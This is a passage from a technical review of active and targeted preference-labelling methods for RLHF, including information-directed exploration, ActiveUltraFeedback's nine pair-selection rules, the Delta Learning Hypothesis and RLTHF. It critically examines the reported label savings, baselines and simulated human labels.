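| Algorithm | Which policy generates the responses | When the models learn | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | From scratch, every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | Every 64 labels | Largest variance among 16 |

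Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000, a measured gain of a little over ten times. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

They also project that the gain will reach 1,000 times at one million labels, which means that offline training would need a billion labels to keep up. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

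w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the value of n at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b determines how fast the win rate approaches 100%. If the new algorithm has a larger b than offline training, its advantage grows with every label. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, its b has to be about 2.2 times that of offline training.

The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If the gain at 20,000 labels stays at 10, lowering the ratio by 15% would give a gain of about 280 at a million labels, and raising it by 15% would give about 3,600. The projection also depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many labels as the measured comparison covers.

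The shape of the curve is doubtful too, because it assumes that both win rates would approach 100% with enough labels. That is impossible on many prompts. If the original model already correctly answers "Positive" to the question about water-rich foods, no amount of training will make people prefer the new model's answer nearly every time. Real win rates should therefore level off below 100%, and the projection cannot show where. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also treats the tenfold gain as solid within the simulator and the thousandfold one as much weaker.

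### How much comes from choosing the pairs

The tenfold gain is the full algorithm's advantage over offline training, and the two differ in much more than which pairs get labels. The full algorithm learns from fresh responses, updates both models continuously and uses the affirmative nudge. It also trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, whereas the offline version uses random pairs. A developer who adopted only the variance rule shouldn't expect to save 90% of the labels.

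Comparing the online algorithm with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of pair selection. Both generate 16 responses and update on the same schedule, but the first chooses a random pair for labeling and the second chooses the pair with the largest variance. The second also has a slightly more complex main head, though Asghari and colleagues found that this head didn't help the other algorithms. From the win-rate curves, they conclude that online learning and exploration each bring large gains, but they don't say how many labels the online algorithm would need to match information-directed exploration. The Weekly Salt interprets the curves as showing that periodic and online training help but don't close the gap. Choosing pairs therefore seems to help substantially, but its share of the tenfold gain remains unclear.

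Periodic training is less useful for separating the two effects because it generates its first 25,600 labels with the original model, just as offline training does. The full algorithm reaches its headline result at 20,000 labels, before the periodic version has made any updates. A shorter period would have tested the benefit of frequent updating more fairly, but would have required training many more models from scratch.

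An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers compared selection rules while holding the policy fixed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) generated 100 responses to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and used different rules to pick two for a simulated annotator to compare. They trained a reward model on the annotator's choices and measured its win rate, which is how often the annotator preferred the response that the model ranked first among 100. The best rule needed far fewer labels than random pairs to reach high win rates, so selection can help even when the policy never changes.

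However, the best rule was *double Thompson sampling*, not the variance rule, which is called *infomax*. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with another head. If the two responses are the same, it tries again. Each response in the resulting pair has some chance of being the best. Infomax can use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response is, which rarely matters to a developer who will never use that response. D-optimal design has the same weakness.

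Asghari and colleagues nevertheless use the variance rule and don't compare it with double Thompson sampling. The weakness may matter less in their setting, because a policy that keeps improving produces fewer poor responses for the rule to waste labels on, but that would need testing.

Their results support using a separate reward model. When they trained the policy online directly from comparisons, as DPO does, the best version improved on offline training but fell well short of the online algorithm with a reward model. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that an explicit reward model can get more from each label.

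### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm collects one label for every prompt, even if the heads give almost identical predictions for all 120 pairs. They suggest choosing prompts as future work, but Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues had already tried it in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023). Their theoretical algorithm first makes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how good the best response to each prompt could be, and picks the prompt with the largest gap between the two. To adapt this to language models, they use DPO and estimate uncertainty with *dropout*, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the output changes. With small labelling budgets, they report improvements of more than 13% over other methods.

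AERO combines prompt selection with an ensemble. For each prompt, the policy generates 20 responses, and each of the ensemble's 20 heads selects the response it scores highest. The prompt goes to the annotator if the heads' selections differ widely, and the ensemble labels it if they mostly coincide. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the annotator's, so that it doesn't train on its own mistakes.

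Singhal and colleagues ran a control on a Llama model with one billion parameters. It sent the same share of prompts to the annotator and differed from AERO only in choosing them at random. Across three runs, AERO had a higher average win rate at every labelling budget they compared. This is good evidence that the ensemble identifies prompts on which labels help more. Over those runs, AERO used 81,800 labels, compared with 192,000 for ordinary online DPO, but it needed about 160 hours of GPU time, compared with 67.

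AERO also drops pairs as toss-ups when the typical head's prediction lies between 29% and 71%. Removing this filter made little difference. But the simulated annotator in the experiment never answers at random, so even its labels on very close pairs carry information. A test with real people, or with a noisy simulator like the one at Google DeepMind, could show a larger benefit from the filter.

### The missing checks with people and benchmarks

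Asghari and colleagues collected no new human labels. The same simulator supplied the training labels and the final win rates, so the win rate would rise even if the policy had only learned to produce responses that the simulator overrates. They also don't describe the algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and the prompts come from an internal collection.

AERO's results show how much a change of judge can matter. Its main win rates also come from the model that supplied the labels, but Singhal and colleagues then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with fixed reference answers. AERO scored 15.3% on a small Qwen model, against 14.2% for the closest earlier method, which also chooses pairs with an ensemble. On two Llama models the scores were almost equal, although AERO had used at least a third fewer labels. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with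 an outside judge, AERO's score on the larger Llama model was not clearly different from that of ordinary online DPO or of the model before training.

Asghari and colleagues don't report general benchmarks before and after training, so their experiments can't show whether the algorithm preserves the base model's other abilities. Their test prompts include maths and coding, but the simulator's preference doesn't measure how many answers are correct. They print one arithmetic problem on which the offline policy makes an algebra mistake and the new policy gets the right answer, but a single chosen example can't show whether Gemma became better or worse at arithmetic overall.

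## ActiveUltraFeedback: nine ways of choosing pairs compared

Asghari and colleagues changed several parts of training at once, so it is hard to tell how much they gained by choosing pairs well. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolated that choice by comparing nine rules for picking the two responses in each comparison, while keeping the prompts, candidate responses, annotator and training method fixed. Rules designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality produced much better policies than a rule based on uncertainty.

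### The pipeline

The main experiment uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt. None of these answers come from the policy being trained, which writes all the candidates in Asghari and colleagues' loop.

An ensemble of 20 small heads scores each response. The average score is the estimated reward, and the spread across the heads sets a lower and an upper bound around it. A selection rule then chooses one pair of responses per prompt. A simulated annotator, the open model Qwen3-235B, rates both responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the one with the higher average is labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the heads train on the labels collected so far.

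Melikidze and colleagues evaluate the resulting data by using it to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. Both start from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama model trained to follow instructions.

Four of the nine rules are fixed heuristics that do not use the ensemble. Three come from research on *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one wins. Melikidze and colleagues designed the other two.

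| Rule | Type | How it chooses the pair | Responses rated per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Heuristic | Two responses at random | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Heuristic | The best of four random responses, and one of the other three | 4 |
| MaxMin | Heuristic | The best and worst of all 30, as rated by the annotator | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Heuristic | Always Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 |
| Infomax | Dueling bandit | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 2 |
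| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Dueling bandit | The top responses in two random draws from within the bounds | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | Dueling bandit | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | 2 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Quality gap | The top response in one random draw and the bottom one in another | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | Quality gap | The pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow | 2 |

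### One prompt with three responses

Suppose the ensemble estimates a reward of 2.5 for response A, with bounds of 2 and 3. Response B has an estimate of 0.5 and much wider bounds, −1.5 and 2.5. Response C has an estimate of −1.5, with bounds of −2.5 and −0.5.

The highest plausible chance that A beats C comes from A's upper bound and C's lower bound, which gives σ(3 + 2.5) = 99.6%. The lowest comes from the opposite bounds, σ(2 + 0.5) = 92%. The same calculation for each pair gives:

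| Pair | Lowest chance that the first wins | Highest chance | Difference | Rules that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38% | 98.9% | 61 points | DTS, MaxMinLCB |
| A and C | 92% | 99.6% | 7 points | DRTS, DeltaUCB |
| B and C | 27% | 99.3% | 72 points | Infomax |

Infomax picks B and C because that pair has the largest difference between the two chances. DeltaUCB uses only the highest chance, so it picks A and C. DTS favours A and B because C's upper bound is below A's lower bound, so C can never come top in a draw. DRTS picks A and C about nine times in ten, and its random draws occasionally lead it to pick B.

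DeltaUCB's choice seems to waste a label, because the ensemble already gives A at least a 92% chance of winning. A pair this predictable would rank very low if pairs were chosen by Fisher information.

### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

The case for choosing A and C comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They propose that a comparison can improve a model even when the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one in some useful way. The difference between the responses, or delta, matters more than how good either one is.

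They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B used an average of 5.9. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. DPO had pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond the heading counts in the training data.

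Geng and colleagues then worked with Tulu 3 8B SFT, the base model that Melikidze and colleagues later used. They took preferred responses from Qwen2.5-3B, which is about as capable as the base model, and rejected ones from the 1.5B version. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tulu's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, produced an average of 63.0.

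Their theory explains how this could work for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector of weights with length 1, and its quality is the cosine of its angle with the ideal weights. If a student scores 0.6 and its two teachers score 0.3 and 0.1, imitating either teacher could make the student worse. But the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the ideal weights. Moving the student along this difference can help, provided the teachers' other differences don't reinforce its mistakes.

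The gains levelled off once the preferred responses were about 0.55 points better than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Two of the 21 model pairings made the base model worse, and both paired Qwen's 72B model with another strong model. During training on these pairings, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to avoid good answers.

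A predictable comparison can therefore be useful to a policy even if it is nearly useless to the ensemble. DPO starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so the implicit reward of every response is zero and the predicted odds for every pair are 50:50. The ensemble's confidence about A and C therefore doesn't reduce how much the pair initially changes the policy.

### Which data trained the best models

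The next table shows the change from the base model, in percentage points, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended answers judged by a language model). RewardBench 2 tests the separately trained reward model. The last column is the annotator's average rating of the preferred responses minus its average for the rejected ones.

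| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average | RewardBench 2 | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 | 0.94 |
| MaxMin | +2.2 | −1.6 | +15.0 | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | +5.5 | +4.7 | +13.0 | +31.6 | +13.7 | +10.0 | 1.63 |
| Infomax | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 | 0.51 |
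| DTS | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | +5.5 | +5.0 | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 | 2.59 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the policy average and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant.

The four rules with a quality gap above 1.6 all improved the policy by more than 11 points on average, and none of the others improved it by as much as 5. Random selection beat all three dueling-bandit rules. DTS found excellent responses, as it is designed to. Its preferred responses had an average rating of 4.86, compared with 4.75 for DRTS. But its rejected responses averaged 4.58, compared with 1.97 for DRTS, so the policy had little contrast to learn from. Infomax often chose small, older models, whose quality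 is hard to predict, so it mostly compared mediocre responses (3.67) with slightly worse ones (3.16).

Studies disagree on whether rejected responses matter this much. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that better preferred responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. However, they also note that DPO has nothing to learn from when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly the same, which is close to what happened with DTS and MaxMinLCB. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed only the source of the rejected responses. When they replaced incorrect code from a 14B model with incorrect code from a 1B model, the trained policy's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

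The largest gap isn't necessarily the best. MaxMin had the widest gap in the table but a lower policy average than DRTS or DeltaUCB. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), pairing responses with rewards about two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst responses.

### Different data for reward models

DeltaQwen produced the best policies and by far the worst reward models, well behind random selection. Infomax shared last place for policies but came fourth for reward models, slightly ahead of random selection. This fits Asghari and colleagues' success with ensemble uncertainty, since they trained their policy largely on a reward model's scores.

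A reward model has to rank many kinds of response, including ones close in quality, so it benefits from varied comparisons. A policy trained with DPO can improve by moving away from clearly bad responses, even if it never learns which of two good ones is better. A model that ranks responses well doesn't necessarily produce good training data. Melikidze and colleagues tried a specialised reward model as the annotator. It scored 84% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74% for Qwen3-235B, but the policies trained on its annotations were significantly worse.

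DeltaQwen's failure may also come from always using the same two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that any difference in the two models' habits then becomes a shortcut for predicting the label. If a fraction p of the stronger model's responses have some feature, such as bullet points, and a fraction q of the weaker model's do, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

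½ + ½ |p − q|

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, for example, bullet points would predict the label 75% of the time. In their own data, Qwen3-32B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs. A reward model could learn to prefer longer responses and look accurate in training, then fail on a benchmark where the better answer is shorter.

Curci and colleagues find that these shortcuts hurt policies too. On a 1B model, the original preference data, which used many generators and a judge, raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. That conflicts with DeltaQwen's first place in the table, but DeltaQwen's lead comes from open-ended chat, which Curci and colleagues' benchmarks didn't include. Without AlpacaEval 2, DeltaQwen's average gain is 7.7 points and DRTS's is 8.3. DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on all 30 models, which should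 weaken the shortcuts, though they still take many rejected responses from the weakest models.

### What "one-sixth of the data" compares

Melikidze and colleagues say that their method can match or beat static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. They compared policies trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB with policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback heuristic or by a dueling-bandit rule. The comparison uses the average of the four benchmarks, and AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about half of DRTS's total gain. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, so active selection reduced the number of pairs needed by only about a third.

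The saving applies only to labels. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours, while the selection loop took 32. The ensemble is also built on an existing reward model, Skywork Reward V2, and the budget doesn't include the labels used to train it. Since DeltaUCB tends to choose pairs with predictable outcomes, the ensemble might supply many of the new labels as well. The experiments don't test this, but DeltaQwen got the best policy average without an annotator.

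The main scores for the two new rules are also somewhat inflated. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings for each active rule and kept the best, separately for policies and for reward models. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the policy gains averaged 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. But the reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from random selection. The repeats may have used settings tuned for policies, which could explain the drop, but the evidence that these rules improve reward models more than random selection does is still much weaker than the main table suggests.

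### Other prompts, algorithms and candidates

DRTS and DeltaUCB also produced better policies than random selection on three other prompt sets, which had between 80,000 and 272,000 prompts. Policies gained 8.8 to 11.4 points with these two methods, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 with random selection. The results were less consistent for reward models, which on the largest set gained 36.0 points with random selection, 34.8 with DRTS and 38.3 with DeltaUCB. All of these experiments used the same 8B base model, so they don't show whether the results transfer to other base models.

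Changing the training algorithm made more difference. Melikidze and colleagues also tried IPO, which aims to raise the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO, which removes the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.6 | +13.5 | +18.1 |
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 |
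| Infomax | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 |

With SimPO, random selection scored only 1.5 points below DRTS, about as much as SimPO's results varied between seeds. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best scores with far fewer pairs, so selection helped mainly when labels were scarce. With IPO, random selection improved the average score but lowered the IFEval score by 9.9 points, while DRTS raised it by 3.0. Infomax with IPO lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 75.8% to 0.1%.

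The gap-seeking rules also need a pool that contains large gaps. In a separate run with all 30 models supplying candidates, DRTS improved the policy by 11.2 points. The gain was 1.7 points with only the 15 largest models and 7.3 with only the 15 smallest. Five large and five small models together gave a gain of 9.0 points with a third as many responses per prompt. A developer who samples every candidate from one strong base model may be closer to the case with the 15 largest models, and might have to add weaker responses for these rules to help.

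## RLTHF: sending probable AI labelling errors to people

The methods so far mostly have people label pairs that have no label yet. A developer could instead have a language model label the whole pool for a cent or two per pair, then pay people to correct its mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, proposes a way to find those mistakes. The method trains a reward model on the AI labels and looks for labels that the reward model fails to reproduce. In the experiments, having people check 6–7% of the pairs led to better policies than using human labels for all of them. However, a reward model had rewritten a fifth to a quarter of those "human" labels, so the comparison was not with purely human labelling.

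### Why a wrong label leaves a low margin

After training the reward model, Xu and colleagues calculate a *margin* for each pair in its training set:

margin = r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)

The chosen response is the one the AI labeller picked. If the margin is negative, the reward model scores the other response higher, even though it trained on that label.

This can happen because the reward model learns patterns that many pairs share. Suppose 100 pairs each contrast a polite response with a rude one, and the AI labeller picks the polite one 80 times. If politeness is the only difference the reward model can use, its best fit gives the polite response an 80% chance of winning every time, a score gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39. The 80 labels that favour the polite response then have a margin of 1.39, and the other 20 have a margin of −1.39, which makes them suspect. A model that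 memorised every label would give them all positive margins, so none would look suspect.

Real training runs show the same pattern. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and used Google's Gemini to confirm suspected errors. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full dataset with DPO. The model's implicit reward matched 71% of the clean labels but only 41% of the labels in the group with confirmed errors.

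In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) averaged the margins of ten reward models on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 label the validation pairs independently. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. A strongly negative margin is therefore good evidence that the label is wrong, but a margin near zero is weak evidence either way.

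### The elbow, the knee and the reflection point

Xu and colleagues sort the pairs from highest to lowest margin and plot the margins as a curve. The curve falls steeply, flattens, then falls steeply again. They call the first bend the *elbow* and the second the *knee*. AI labels before the elbow are mostly right, and those after the knee are the least reliable.

The *reflection point* is further down, where the margin is as far below zero as the elbow's is above it. Past this point, the reward model's score contradicts the AI label so strongly that the method flips the label without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point and work back towards the knee.

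Suppose the elbow is at a margin of 3, the knee at 0 and the reflection point at −3, and that the method currently excludes unreviewed pairs with margins between 0 and 1.5. Five pairs might then fare as follows:

| Margin | Reward model's probability for the AI label | Position | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Before the elbow | The method keeps the AI label |
| 2 | 88% | Between the elbow and the knee | The method keeps the AI label |
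| 0.8 | 69% | Just before the knee | The pair sits out the next round of training |
| −1.5 | 18% | Between the knee and the reflection point | A person labels the pair |
| −4.5 | 1% | Past the reflection point | The method flips the AI label |

RLTHF sends people the pair with a margin of −1.5, because its AI label is more likely to be wrong. Choosing pairs with predicted odds near 50:50 would put the pair with a margin of 0.8 first. Unlike both rules, conflict-aware sampling compares the reward model with the base model's own probabilities.

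The developer then trains a new reward model on the corrected data and ranks all the pairs again, including those left out of training. To save labels, Xu and colleagues do this on a random quarter of the dataset and use the final reward model to label the rest. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, so a quarter is about 40,000. People label 4% of those, or about 1,600 pairs, in each round. Six rounds take about 9,700 labels, 6% of the full dataset. At Banerjee and colleagues' price, those labels would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for labelling every pair.

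### Back-off and amplification

If a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, those 40,000 pairs contain about 10,000 errors. The first 1,600 human labels have little effect among so many errors, so Xu and colleagues use two settings to give the human labels more influence.

The *back-off ratio* controls how far before the knee the method stops accepting AI labels. A higher ratio removes more errors but leaves less varied training data. Xu and colleagues use 60% for three rounds, then lower it to 40%, 20% and finally 10% as the labels improve. The *amplification ratio* is the number of times each human label appears in the training set. They set it to 4, so 1,600 human labels become 6,400 training examples.

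To test these settings, they ran five rounds with GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, as the AI labeller. They used HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the reference label:

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
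| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without back-off and amplification, the human labels added almost nothing. It isn't clear which setting matters more, because Xu and colleagues switched both off together and didn't test amplification without back-off. In separate runs with back-off fixed at 60%, showing each human label only once slowed the early gains. Showing each label eight times made later rounds worse, probably because the reward model overfitted to those labels.

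Collecting the labels over several rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than collecting them all at once. Very small batches brought no clear further benefit, so Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the budget into about two batches.

### Results with GPT-4o

With GPT-4o as the labeller, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the dataset, and accuracy on TL;DR rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labelled 7%. The final reward models then labelled the full datasets, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

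Xu and colleagues compare RLTHF with a baseline in which people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs and the rest keep their AI labels. They report that, with 6% human annotation, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as the baseline on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. These ratios imply that random selection gained only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

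But this baseline was bound to do badly. If a quarter of the AI labels are wrong, replacing a random 6% of them corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. Xu and colleagues call it a strawman, and as they describe it, it has neither amplification nor back-off. Without those two settings, targeted labels gained only about a point too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right pairs. A fairer test would give random labels the same amplification and back-off. It would also help to know how well a reward model does when trained on the 9,700 human labels alone.

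Xu and colleagues then used the labels to train policies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on good responses, trained it further with DPO on each set of labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with the model before DPO. The win rates were:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
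| Reference labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat the full set of reference labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With about 4,000 test prompts, the standard error on each difference is roughly one point, and Xu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The lead is probably real but could be small. They measured win rates only on the task each policy was trained for, so the effect on its other abilities is unknown.

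### What stood in for the human labels

The "human" labels used throughout these experiments were simulated. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues explain that they produced them by training a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipping every label with a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

Labels that disagreed with the reward model's scores were flipped, and the rest were kept. Every reference label therefore favours the response that the reward model scores higher, so the "human" annotator in RLTHF is simulated, and its labels never contradict one another.

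This explains accuracy figures that would be implausible with real annotators. Bai, Jones and colleagues introduced HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. A recent model by Song and colleagues matched 68.5% of the original test labels. For the TL;DR comparisons, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Some of these pairs have no right answer. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which 22 votes split evenly.

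A rough calculation reconciles the figures. Suppose the reference labels match the original ones on 75% of test pairs, and a reward model matches the reference labels on 91.8%, with its misses spread evenly. It would then match the original labels on

0.918 × 0.75 + 0.082 × 0.25 = 71%

of pairs, which is close to what other models achieve. RLTHF's high accuracy shows that one reward model can learn to imitate another from relatively few of its labels. It doesn't show that the model predicts people's choices 90% of the time.

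Xu and colleagues flipped labels because human errors tend to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends for review, and these errors would then spread through later rounds. They expect people to make fewer mistakes when they have far fewer pairs to judge. That is plausible but untested, and amplification would put four copies of each remaining mistake into the training data.

Xu and colleagues probably flipped too many labels as well. In Wang and colleagues' check, GPT-4 agreed with the original label slightly more than half the time when the margin was near zero, so flipping those labels is no better than guessing. In Song and colleagues' audit, Gemini flagged about 15% of randomly chosen training pairs as faulty, well below the 25% that Xu and colleagues flipped.

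### Does filtering explain the win over human labels?

Xu and colleagues attribute RLTHF's lead to noise and bias in the human labels, which the back-off filters out. But the labels that scored 55.7% on HH-RLHF were a reward model's preferences. Inconsistency between annotators might explain why these labels did better than the original human labels, which scored 51.0%, but not why RLTHF did better than the reward model's labels.

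The reference reward model trained on all the human labels, including the noisy ones, while RLTHF's trained on a mixture of GPT-4o's labels and reference labels that left out many of the doubtful pairs. Leaving out those pairs may have helped RLTHF's model, or GPT-4o may have corrected some of the reference model's mistakes. Claude might also have favoured policies shaped by another language model's labels, though GPT-4o's labels alone produced the lowest win rates. Training a reward model on the human labels with the same back-off would help separate these explanations.

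Other studies of filtering or correcting preference data give mixed results. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data before training Llama-3-8B with DPO. On Anthropic's data, removing the lowest-margin pairs raised the average gold reward from 6.00 to 6.33, but flipping their labels lowered it to 5.25. Xu and colleagues found that flipping helped, so the benefit may depend on the model, the judge or the number of labels flipped. Song and colleagues gained only about half a percentage point of test accuracy by repairing HH-RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward models less accurate, and that it was better to include even labels given with low confidence.

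### Shared errors that escape review

The margin reveals an error only if the reward model hasn't learned to make it too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds that reward models tolerate a good deal of random label flipping, but an AI labeller's mistakes are often systematic. Bai and colleagues give an example of the kind of mistake that could go undetected. Asked how US presidential elections work, one response admitted that it didn't know, and the other gave a fluent explanation with errors, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. If an AI labeller consistently made the same choice, a reward model trained on its labels would give those pairs high margins, and RLTHF would keep the wrong labels among its most trusted data.

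The damage this does depends on how consistent the labeller is. Suppose it picks the wrong response in 70 of 100 similar pairs. The reward model learns the wrong pattern, and the 30 correct labels get margins of ln(30/70) = −0.85. If people review those 30 and confirm them, fourfold amplification gives them a weight of 120 against 70. The next reward model then learns the right pattern, and the 70 wrong labels become the ones flagged as probable errors.

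If the labeller is wrong in 90 pairs, the ten correct labels have a total weight of only 40 after amplification, so the wrong pattern persists. The correct labels have margins of about −2.2, so if the reflection point is at −2, the method flips them without review and all 100 labels end up wrong. If the labeller is wrong every time, no margin is negative and nobody reviews any of the pairs.

Xu and colleagues include one safeguard. Before the first round, people check a small sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. This should catch an AI labeller that is using the wrong criteria, but an error affecting 2% of high-margin pairs would appear about three times in 160 pairs and look like ordinary disagreement.

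Reward models that haven't trained on the suspect labels provide a more independent check. Yeh and Li used a committee of six public reward models and removed pairs when most of the models disagreed with the label. This gave the highest gold reward of the 13 methods on all four of their datasets, including 7.29 on Anthropic's dataset. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the committee's advantage over margin-based removal on that dataset was much smaller.

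In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine AI and human labels on a much larger scale, starting from 40 million pairs. In the automatic stage, pairs skip further AI labelling if the current reward model agrees with the existing label, which creates the same blind spot as in RLTHF. But they also train a second reward model only on labels that people have verified, and reject pairs whose labels it contradicts. This can catch errors the first model learned from AI labels, as long as the verified data contains similar cases.

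Their experiments also give more direct evidence that human checking helps. Filtering a random sample of pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. In a separate test, most of the benefit depended on giving annotators guidelines and tools such as search engines.

Developers using RLTHF could also reserve some human labels for randomly chosen high-margin pairs. With 300 such labels, an error affecting 5% of those pairs would appear about 15 times, which might be enough to see what the mistakes have in common.

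## Conflict-aware sampling: how it finds disagreement and why that might matter

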